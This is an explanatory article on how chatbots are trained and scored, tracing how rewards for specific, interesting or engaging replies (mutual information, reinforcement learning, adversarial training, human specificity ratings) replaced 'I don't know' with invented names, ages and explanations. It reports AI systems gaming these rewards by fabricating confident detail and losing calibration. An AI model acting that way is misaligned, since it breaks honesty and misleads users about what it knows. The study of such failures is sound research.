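# Rewarding specific replies in chatbots: generic answers, invented detail and honest uncertainty

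## How chatbots are trained and how their replies are judged

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Since about 2015 most research chatbots have run on neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that researchers fit to large collections of text. The early ones answered many different messages with "I don't know" or something equally uninformative. Researchers responded by favouring specific and interesting replies, in training and when scoring finished systems. But a specific reply can be false, and a system that lacks the relevant information may score better by inventing an answer than by admitting that it doesn't know.

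*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) sorts the systems of that period into question-answering agents, agents that complete tasks such as booking a restaurant, and social chatbots for company and small talk. Specificity first became a goal for social chatbots, where a dull reply is a serious failing and a wrong one often does little harm. Today's assistants do all three jobs in the same conversation, so behaviour that is harmless in small talk can turn up in an answer about medicine.

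### Predicting the next word

Underneath nearly every modern chatbot is a language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next word a probability. After "so long and thanks for", the model in their example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

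To produce text, the program picks one word, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Once "all" is in place, the example model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the two-word continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives a probability for a whole reply to a message:

P(reply | message) = P(word 1 | message) × P(word 2 | message, word 1) × …

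Likelihood training adjusts the network's numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to text that people wrote. The training program minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training text. A word that the model gave a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.8, a word at 0.05 has a loss of about 3, and a word at 1 has a loss of 0. After each batch of text, the program shifts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

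Social chatbots are trained on recorded conversations, split into messages and the replies that followed them. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, trained theirs on DailyDialog, a collection of about 80,000 turns in which learners of English practise talking about everyday topics such as holidays and food. A chatbot trained this way models the replies people tend to give, which are not necessarily good ones.

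Likelihood training does not directly teach a model which replies are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language. It still learns a great deal of correct information, because true sentences tend to be more common than any particular false alternative, but the training rewards true sentences only because people wrote them down.

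### Choosing one reply

Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into a single reply. The simplest method picks the most probable word every time. This can miss the most probable reply overall, because a highly probable first word sometimes leads to improbable continuations. Many systems therefore use beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and drops the lowest-scoring ones as it goes.

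Another method is sampling, in which the program draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, so "all" has a 44% chance of being chosen. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four words above were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. A temperature above 1 instead gives unlikely words a greater chance.

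Developers can also have the system generate several candidate replies and pick the one that scores highest on another measure, such as specificity. This changes what the user reads without changing the model.

### Fine-tuning and rewards

A model trained only for likelihood on general text is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request: "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a plausible continuation, since lists of such requests exist, but it doesn't answer the request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller collection of text that developers choose for a purpose. For assistants, the collection usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response.

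Fine-tuning on good responses doesn't show the model what to avoid, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a person or another language model sees two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Jurafsky and Martin give examples adapted from a public dataset. For the question "What is malaria?", the chosen reply quotes a description of the disease from a US health agency, and the rejected reply is "I don't know what malaria is." Another question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruits. The rejected reply is "Yes." The chosen reply begins with "I don't really know" but then falsely states that in the US all processed foods that come in a bottle are called smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin remark that such data still seem to help as long as the chosen reply is better than the rejected one. However, a comparison records only which reply the judge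 preferred, and both replies may be wrong.

Raters can compare only a limited number of replies, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a message and a reply and returns a number. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends on the gap between their two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

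If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Learning a reward from people is attractive because many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact formula, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Whether a reply is interesting is a clear example.

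In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then generates replies, each reply gets a score as its reward, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons.) The score need not come from human preferences; in mathematics, it can come from checking the final answer. For small talk, Gao and colleagues describe a reward based on user engagement, measured by the average number of turns in a conversation. They report that Microsoft's XiaoIce, a social chatbot with more than 660 million users at the time, aimed for long-run engagement of this sort. The number of turns may be a fair sign that people enjoy talking to the system, but it doesn't directly measure whether its replies are true.

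"Reward" can also mean any number that training or reply selection is meant to maximize. A specificity score used to rank candidate replies is a reward in this broader sense, even if no reinforcement learning is involved.

### Rating the results

When questions have one right answer, researchers can measure a system's accuracy by asking it a set of them, preferably ones absent from its training text, and counting the correct replies. A conversation has no set of right answers to check against, so researchers mostly ask people to judge the replies. They often hire crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through a website.

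In a typical study, Khayrallah and Sedoc drew 100 messages at random and had four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate each system's reply from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and interestingness. They threw out the ratings of workers who agreed too little with the others. Replies written by people averaged 4.9 for fluency and 4.6 for coherence but only 4.0 for interestingness. None of the three scales measures truth, so a plausible invention could score well on all of them, though a worker might well mark down an absurd reply as incoherent. Google's ratings for its chatbots Meena and LaMDA include a question about specificity.

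Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so a language model now often scores replies instead, following written instructions. Jurafsky and Martin recommend checking such a judge against human experts on a small sample. They also warn about Goodhart's law, the observation that a score stops being a reliable guide to quality once people start aiming at it. Their example is a popular machine translation score that counts how many words a translation shares with a human translator's version. Developers who tune a system to that score may get more shared words without getting better translations. An interestingness rating can fail in the same way once training starts to push it upward.

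### Fabrication, abstention and calibration

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The chatbot was fabricating, which means presenting specific content as fact without a good basis for it.

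"Hallucination" is a more common word than "fabrication", but its meaning varies. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements, while Jurafsky and Martin apply it to factual errors generally, with emphasis on invented people and facts. Fabrication excludes widespread errors that a model repeats from its training text, because the model didn't invent them. It includes baseless guesses that happen to be true. A model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, but it has no better basis for the correct guess than for the wrong ones.

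Abstention means declining to answer. "I don't know" would have been a reasonable abstention on the birthday question. OpenAI sorts replies to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and considers errors worse than abstentions. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and nobody would want to use it.

Whether a chatbot should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be right, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the other forecasts match in the same way. Likewise, a chatbot is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

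Calibration differs from accuracy. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but not much help. Calibration can also get worse during training. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities closely matched its rate of correct answers after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Those probabilities are internal to the model, while users read its words, and Jurafsky and Martin note that a model may use a word like "definitely" for a wrong answer.

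### Quantity and Quality

The British philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a cooperative activity. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) lists maxims that people normally expect one another to follow, two of which are relevant here. The maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", to which Grice adds, with some doubts, that it should not be more informative than that. The maxim of Quality is to try to say what is true, and in particular, "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice compares talk to practical help. He illustrates Quantity with someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects four, not two or six, and Quality with someone making a cake who needs sugar and does not expect salt.

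Khayrallah and Sedoc apply Grice's maxims to chatbots using the question "What color is grass?" The reply "I don't know" breaks the maxim of Quantity because it gives no information, while "Grass is purple" gives enough information but breaks the maxim of Quality because it is false.

The colour of grass is an easy case because the answer is available and "Green" would satisfy both maxims. Khayrallah and Sedoc write that "I don't know" violates Quantity when the system could have given a better or more informative answer. Often it could not, and then the maxims conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes such conflicts as common. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. The other, asked where the friend lives, replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the person asking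 needs, but the speaker does not know the town and would have no evidence for naming one. The person asking can work this out, so the vague reply also conveys the limit of the speaker's knowledge. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "Sometime in autumn" with the bluff "September 30" as answers to a question about a date.

Grice ranked the maxim of Quality, which concerns truthfulness, above the maxim of Quantity, which concerns informativeness. He thought it worse to say something one believes false than to be long-winded, and he considered leaving truthfulness off the list because the other maxims apply only once a speaker has met it. A reward is a single number, so unless developers build in a similar priority, a reply can make up in informativeness what it loses in truth. If the raters weren't asked about truth, a false reply may lose little.

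## Generic replies in early neural chatbots and the first methods against them

Most neural chatbots of 2015 used a design developed for machine translation. One part of the network processes the message and another generates the reply. Likelihood training adjusts both parts to make the recorded reply to each message more probable. This design suits translation because good translations of a sentence all mean much the same thing, but good replies to a message may have nothing in common. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) gives the example of "What did you do today?", which has many plausible answers.

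### How often the stock phrases appeared

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained chatbots on OpenSubtitles, which contains 60 to 70 million lines of film dialogue. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know", but four phrases made up 32% of their standard chatbot's replies: "I don't know", a longer version ending in "what you are talking about", "Oh my god", and a remark that something didn't seem a good idea. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers one phrase and the second covers four, but the gap is large.

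The chatbot answered simple messages such as "How are you doing?" sensibly, but resorted to the stock phrases as messages became more complicated. The training data may have made this worse. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so the researchers treated every line as a reply to the line before it, even when both lines came from the same character or from different scenes. The previous line could therefore be irrelevant, which made a phrase that fits anything a fairly safe prediction.

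Specific replies were among the candidates, but they ranked too low for the chatbot to use them. The table shows some scores for replies to "How old are you?" from a model trained on 20 million pairs. Each score is the reply's log probability averaged over its words, and the last column converts it into a typical probability per word.

| Reply | Average log-probability | Typical probability per word |
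|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.79 | 0.45 |
| I'm fine. | −1.06 | 0.35 |
| I'm all right. | −1.17 | 0.31 |
| I'm not sure. | −1.17 | 0.31 |
| Twenty-five. | −1.64 | 0.19 |
| Five. | −1.66 | 0.19 |
| Eight. | −1.71 | 0.18 |

The top four replies are the model's highest-ranked candidates. Li and colleagues picked the three ages by hand from further down the list. "I'm fine" ranks above all three ages, although it doesn't answer the question.

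### Where the generic replies came from

Li and colleagues attributed generic replies to the likelihood objective, which measures how probable a reply is given the message, but not how probable the message is given the reply. "I don't know" is a passable reply to almost any question, so it is reasonably probable whatever the question.

A model can favour a generic reply even when most people give a specific answer. Suppose 60% of film characters who are asked their age state one, spread evenly over 60 ages, and 2% say "I don't know". Each age then has a probability of 1%. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will still rank "I don't know" above every age, because the probability of a specific answer is divided among 60 ages.

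In this example, the generic reply results as much from how the reply is chosen as from the training. Sampling from the same model would produce an age 60% of the time. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in a chatbot trained on Twitter conversations. Beam search with 200 partial replies, which searches thoroughly for the most probable reply, gave less varied output than taking the most probable word at each step. They knew sampling would add variety, but thought it better to find the right objective than to "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it."

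Csaky and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. Some messages appear with many different replies, and some replies appear after many different messages. They argue that a model trained on such pairs learns a kind of average. To find the worst cases, they calculated the entropy of each message, which measures how unpredictable its replies are:

H(message) = −Σ p(reply | message) × log₂ p(reply | message)

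The probabilities are frequencies in the training data. A message that always gets the same reply has an entropy of 0, and one that appears three times with three different replies has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Applying the same calculation to the messages that precede a reply gives the reply's entropy, which is high for "I don't know" because it follows many different messages.

They applied this to DailyDialog, the collection of everyday English conversations that Khayrallah and Sedoc also used, and deleted pairs with an entropy above 1. Pairs with high-entropy replies made up about 7% of the data. The chatbot trained without them beat the one trained on all the data on 16 of 17 automatic measures, and its replies averaged 10.9 words instead of 8.6. They also tried grouping similar sentences before calculating entropy, so that "How are you?" and "How are you, Nancy?" would count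 together, but this worked less well.

These results are weaker than they look, because Csaky and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the replies. Their own checks also cast doubt on the automatic measures. On Twitter data, human replies drawn at random from the training set, regardless of the message, scored better than every trained chatbot on several of these measures.

Khayrallah and Sedoc suspected that many of the models were just badly tuned. To test this directly, they devised Relative Utterance Quantity (RUQ), named after Grice's maxim of Quantity. For each message in the training data, RUQ compares the model's score for "I don't know" with its score for the reply that followed in the data. The RUQ score is the percentage of messages for which the real reply scores higher. A model should do well on this test because it was trained on those replies.

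With settings borrowed from a machine translation benchmark, the true reply won only 28.5% of the time. Khayrallah and Sedoc then tried other settings, including vocabulary size and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. They got good results from a small vocabulary of 4,000 to 8,000 word pieces and from label smoothing, which stops training from pushing the probability of any one word to 1. In the best model, the true reply won 95.3% of the time. Entropy filtering with the original settings raised the figure only to 37.9%, and filtering combined with tuning reached 89.2%.

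So neither the data nor likelihood training forces a model to rank "I don't know" above replies it has already trained on. However, a network can partly memorise its training pairs, and the scores were lower on new messages. Better tuning also did little to improve the conversation. The table gives the crowdworkers' average ratings out of 5, which were all lower than those for replies written by people.

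| Training data and settings | True reply beats "I don't know" | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, original settings | 28.5% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Full data, tuned | 95.3% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, original settings | 37.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Tuning on the full data almost eliminated the preference for "I don't know", so poor tuning probably explains much of that problem in these models. But interestingness rose by only 0.1, which suggests that a chatbot can stop preferring the phrase and still be dull. The most interesting chatbot was also the least coherent.

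### Maximum mutual information

Li and colleagues proposed to replace likelihood with mutual information, which measures how much a message and a reply have to do with each other. Write S for the message (the source) and T for the reply (the target). Their mutual information compares the probability of seeing the two together with the probability of seeing them together by chance:

log [ p(S, T) / ( p(S) × p(T) ) ] = log p(T | S) − log p(T)

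The right-hand side follows because p(S, T) equals p(S) × p(T | S), so p(S) cancels. The first term is the ordinary likelihood score. The second subtracts the reply's probability regardless of the message, so a reply scores well only if this message makes it more likely than usual. Li and colleagues added a weight, λ (lambda), to control the size of the penalty:

score(T) = log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

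In another example with made-up numbers, a chatbot could answer "How old are you?" with "I don't know" or "Twenty-eight". "I don't know" has a log-probability of −4 given the question and −5 overall. "Twenty-eight" has −7 given the question and −12 overall, since people rarely say it in other contexts. The scores are −4 + 5λ for "I don't know" and −7 + 12λ for "Twenty-eight".

| λ | "I don't know" | "Twenty-eight" |
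|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −7.0 |
| 0.3 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The two scores are equal when 7λ = 3, so the specific reply scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.43. The question makes "I don't know" about 2.7 times as likely as usual and "Twenty-eight" about 148 times as likely.

Applied directly, the formula sometimes selected ungrammatical replies. Fluent sentences are probable, as generic ones are, so subtracting log p(T) penalises both. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, and added an adjustment for length. They called this version MMI-antiLM. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, and "antiLM" refers to the penalty on replies that are probable under the language model.

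Their other version, MMI-bidi, comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives log p(T) = log p(T | S) + log p(S) − log p(S | T). Substituting this into the score, and dropping log p(S) because it is the same for every candidate reply, leaves:

score(T) = (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term is the probability of the message given the reply. A reader could make a decent guess at the question from "Twenty-eight", while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. To calculate this term, Li and colleagues trained a second network on the same pairs with messages and replies swapped. The system can calculate the term only for a complete reply, so it first generates a long list of candidates in the ordinary way and then reorders it. The candidates are usually grammatical, but reordering can't help much if they are all dull.

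In both versions, the researchers trained ordinary likelihood models and used mutual information only to choose among replies, so they could change λ without retraining. The score is, in a broad sense, a reward for contextual specificity, because it is high when a reply is closely tied to the message it answers.

### What the method achieved

Li and colleagues measured variety by counting the different two-word sequences in a system's replies and dividing by the total number of words. They also used BLEU, a machine translation score based on overlap with human-written text. Both scores improved on both collections.

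| System | BLEU, Twitter | Variety, Twitter | BLEU, film dialogue | Variety, film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

MMI-bidi did better on Twitter, while MMI-antiLM did better on film dialogue. Li and colleagues attributed this to the candidate lists for film dialogue, which were so conservative that reordering them made less difference.

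In the human evaluation, five crowdworkers compared pairs of replies from different systems to 1,000 Twitter messages. MMI-bidi beat the likelihood system by an average of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). It beat two older systems, built on phrase-by-phrase translation, by 0.28 and 0.29. The older systems were more varied than MMI-bidi by the count of word pairs, so the crowdworkers were evidently responding to something other than variety.

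The judges, however, had instructions to prefer replies that were more specific to the message and the preceding conversation. Their verdict shows that the method made replies more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would have preferred those replies without the instruction. The BLEU comparison on Twitter also tended to penalise dull replies, because the researchers had selected the test conversations partly for interestingness. In a separate test without the instruction, judges gave MMI-bidi an average of 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but they didn't rate any other system on that scale.

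### Peter, Tyler or Daniel

When it used mutual information to choose replies, the film chatbot no longer answered "What is your name?" with "I don't know". Its top candidates included "Peter", "Tyler", "Daniel" and "My name is John". For "How old are you?" they included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "Five" and "Eight". The chatbot had no name or age, so it had no basis for any of these answers.

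Neither formula measures whether a reply is true. Both use only probabilities of text given other text, learned from film dialogue. In the worked example, "Twenty-four" would get the same score as "Twenty-eight" if it were equally common, whichever was correct. "I don't know" loses the same number of points for being common whether it is an evasion or an honest report.

The Twitter chatbot's replies changed in similar ways. When asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the likelihood system answered "I don't even know", while MMI-bidi answered "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which contains a number but isn't a length of time. When another message said that biscuits were waiting, MMI-bidi's reply was a promise to send a picture on getting home.

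Li and colleagues wanted chatbots that produce varied and interesting conversation, and none of these results was a failure by that standard. A film character called Peter is more interesting to talk to than one who doesn't know his own name. They also noted that a chatbot that always gives non-committal replies may seem uncooperative. But the results show that a method can replace "I don't know" with a specific answer without giving the system any new information.

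### Copying the question

Mutual information can also reward a reply for repeating the message. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, give the example of someone being asked what they did with a man in a bar last night. The ordinary chatbot replied "Nothing at all." MMI ranked "I have done nothing with him in the bar last night" higher, because although it adds no information, the question is very easy to recover from it.

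Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on DailyDialog by measuring what share of a reply's words also appeared in the previous turn. The overlap was 15.6% for the ordinary chatbot, 26.7% for MMI-antiLM and 31.5% for MMI-bidi. Both MMI versions used a wider range of words than the ordinary chatbot, as in the original study. But when 20 graduate students chatted with the systems and rated how much specific information they gave, the average scores were 3.05 for the ordinary chatbot, 3.10 for MMI-antiLM and 3.02 for MMI-bidi. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but the overlap figures support their explanation.

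In a related criticism, Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that MMI-bidi addresses the relevance of replies and not their diversity, because it scores how well the reply predicts the message. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) separates diversity from informativeness. A chatbot that alternates between "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse but uninformative, which counting different words can't detect. One that always says "I like music", and never "I like jazz", is informative but not diverse.

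The method that Zhou and colleagues proposed keeps the basic idea of mutual information but changes the comparison. They scramble the earlier conversation, for example by shuffling sentences or dropping nouns, and reward a reply according to how much its probability falls:

reward = log p(reply | real conversation) − log p(reply | scrambled conversation)

"I don't know" is about as likely either way, so it receives little reward. Training with this reward, plus a penalty for replies whose probability hardly changes, raised the students' rating for specific information to 3.34 without increasing the overlap with the previous turn. The reward is a more careful measure of contextual specificity, but it still doesn't account for whether a reply is true.

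### Reinforcement learning and adversarial training

A dull reply often leads to another dull reply. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, let two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and trained them to keep the conversation going. They started from a model already trained for mutual information and gave each turn a reward made up of three weighted scores:

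reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

The ease-of-answering score penalises turns that are likely to provoke a dull answer. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and calculated how likely an ordinary chatbot would be to give one of them next. The more likely it was, the lower the reward. Gao and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the user engaged. Li and colleagues expected it to discourage dull replies that were not on the list as well. The new-information score penalises a speaker for repeating its own previous turn, and the coherence score uses probabilities in both directions, much as MMI-bidi does.

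Crowdworkers compared the new system with the mutual-information chatbot. They preferred the new system's single replies 40% of the time and the old one's 36% of the time, with ties making up the rest. They found the new system's replies easier to respond to by 52% to 23%, and preferred its simulated five-turn conversations by 72% to 12%. Its simulated conversations also lasted longer, at 4.5 turns against 3.4, but this measure favours the new system because the researchers counted a conversation as over when a speaker used a phrase from a list of eight dull replies or repeated itself, which is close to what training had penalised.

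The sample replies show several ways of avoiding "I don't know". Asked "What's your full name?", the old system said "I have no idea" and the new one said "What's yours?" Asked "How much time do you have here?", the new system said "Ten seconds." Asked about playing football, the old system said no and the new one said "Yes. I love football!" Turning the question round invents nothing, but like the invented answers, it earns its reward by giving the other speaker something to respond to. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and thought rewards from real people would be better.

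A year later, some of the same researchers tried to avoid writing the reward by hand. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), Li, Monroe and colleagues trained two networks against each other. The generator writes replies, and the discriminator uses the conversation to estimate the probability that a person wrote the reply. That probability is the generator's reward. If people rarely use a stock phrase in a certain context, the discriminator can learn to give it a low probability there.

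Their example is another question about a name, which a person answered with "I am John" and the chatbot with "I don't know". The basic method gives every word of the chatbot's reply the same negative reward, although "I" is a good start. An improved version scores each partial reply, so that the negative reward goes to "don't" and "know". The discriminator cannot check whether the speaker is called John. It learns what human answers look like, and people who are asked for their name usually give one.

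Adversarial training was also hard to keep stable. If the discriminator became too good, every reply got a low reward and the generator couldn't learn what a good one looked like. Li and colleagues had to keep mixing in human replies as examples. They also dropped very short replies from the training data and gave less weight to replies made of common words, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the discriminator. Zhou and colleagues later found that adversarial training hardly increased the variety of words, and the students rated the adversarially trained chatbot slightly below the ordinary one for specific information.

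Zhang and colleagues combined adversarial training with mutual information, which they included in the training itself. They objected that the 2015 method reorders candidates without teaching the chatbot to produce more informative ones. Judges found their best system more informative than MMI-bidi, but only by 51.6% to 48.4%, and human replies beat their system by 61.5% to 38.5%.

In one of their examples, someone asks why a company makes such poor phones, and whether that is against "the Japanese code". The person who replied in the original conversation pointed out that the company is Korean. The likelihood chatbot answered "I don't know how to use it." The best new system answered "Because they aren't available in Japan." This answer fits the question better than the stock phrase and offers an explanation, but the explanation has no apparent basis and doesn't correct the mistake about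 the company's nationality.

### Setting the level of specificity

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot with an adjustable level of specificity, measured by how rare its words are. A word's rarity is the logarithm of the total number of replies divided by the number that contain it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a collection of 100,000 replies, a word that occurs in half of them scores 0.7 before rescaling, and a word that occurs in ten scores 9.2.

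One method, weighted decoding, adds a bonus for rare words while the system is choosing each word. These are replies to someone who is studying law:

| Weight on rare words | Reply |
|---|---|
| −5 | Oh |
| 0 | That sounds like a lot of fun! |
| 3 | The same remark, then a question about how long the person has been studying |
| 7 | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test |

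At a weight of 7, the reply was already nonsense, though it took the form of a personal history. At 10, it was a string of unrelated foreign words. See and colleagues also tried labelling every training reply with its level of rarity, so that the chatbot learned what replies at each level look like. This method gave a narrower range of rarity and fewer absurd replies. At a high setting, the chatbot told the law student, "That sounds like a rewarding career!"

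Crowdworkers held six-turn conversations with 28 versions of the chatbot, and more than 100 workers rated each one. The chatbot was most engaging at a weight of 4, which made its words about as rare as those in the human conversations. This version scored higher than one that controlled only repetition for interestingness, engagement and listening, but lower for fluency and making sense. When workers compared whole conversations side by side, 75.5% found it more interesting, and 84.1% said the same of the version with a weight of 6. Repetition was a bigger problem than generic replies, and reducing it improved every rating.

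Workers most often said they chose the specific chatbot because it gave more information. Another common reason was that it described its life in more detail. Each chatbot in the study had a persona of a few invented sentences, such as one about a favourite season, so some invention was part of the task. The workers weren't rating truth, so an invented detail wouldn't have counted against the chatbot unless it contradicted something in the conversation. A rare word isn't necessarily a detail, as the philosophy test shows, but raising the weight is one way to get more of both.

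### Sameness in large language models

Large language models no longer answer a third of all messages with the same four phrases. This may be partly because fine-tuning uses comparisons that rank an informative reply above one like "I don't know what malaria is". Recent research on sameness is about a different problem. A model may give nearly the same answer every time someone asks it the same open question, and other models may give that answer too.

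Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 replies to each from every model they tested. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to calculate the similarity between replies, with 1 as the maximum. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Sometimes the wording also matched. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

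Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Replies from 25 models appeared to form two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. These replies are specific to the request, so they aren't generic in the older sense. "Time is a river" would be a poor answer to "How old are you?", and it would score highly on mutual information because the request for a metaphor makes it much more likely than usual. A chatbot can therefore fit every reply closely to the message and still give the same reply to everyone who sends that message.

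Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies, so they don't dispute that one idea dominates. But a weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons. Much of this variety came from five models that often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

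Their more serious objection concerns the baseline for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, because they shared a topic and a style. Replies in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and style don't explain all of their similarity.

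Neither team collected a matching set of replies from people, who might also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore leave open whether models are unusually repetitive, but they found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied. Jiang and colleagues had tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, which reduced the most extreme repetition but still left 61% of pairs above 0.8. They also see changes to training as an important part of the solution.

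## Specificity and interestingness as human ratings

Researchers can calculate mutual information, entropy and word rarity from text alone. In 2020, a team at Google instead asked people to rate chatbot replies. Google first used these ratings to compare finished chatbots, and by 2022 it was also using them to train a chatbot and choose its replies.

### Two questions about each reply

Google's chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It was trained on likelihood alone, with no reward for being specific. To evaluate it, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. Replies that didn't make sense were counted as not specific.

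In their example, someone says, "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" makes sense, but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. A chatbot's sensibleness is the percentage of its replies that make sense to the raters, and its specificity is the percentage that they find specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of these two percentages.

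The second question is there because a chatbot can make sense by giving safe, generic replies. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". They tested it on 1,477 short conversations, alongside Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT and human-written replies.

| Source of replies | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
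| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

On sensibleness alone, GenericBot beats DialoGPT. The average reverses the order.

The raters accepted "I don't know" as an answer to a question about the speaker's favourite island, but marked it as not making sense when the speaker had already chosen Fiji and was asked what was nice about it. The first rating question, whether a reply makes sense, therefore catches some evasions, at least where the speaker obviously ought to have an answer.

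In a second test, people chatted freely with each system, usually for 14 to 28 turns. Meena had an SSA of 72% in these conversations, which rose to 79% after the researchers adjusted its sampling and blocked replies that repeated earlier turns. People talking to each other scored 86%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56% each, DialoGPT scored 48%, and XiaoIce scored 31%. XiaoIce was at a disadvantage because its developers had aimed for long-run engagement, and because most of the volunteers who tested it shared one account, which interfered with the profile it builds of each user.

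The human score of 86% is the average of 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues attribute people's unspecific replies to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge. So people sometimes lose points because they don't know something, and a chatbot that always gave a plausible, specific reply would outscore them.

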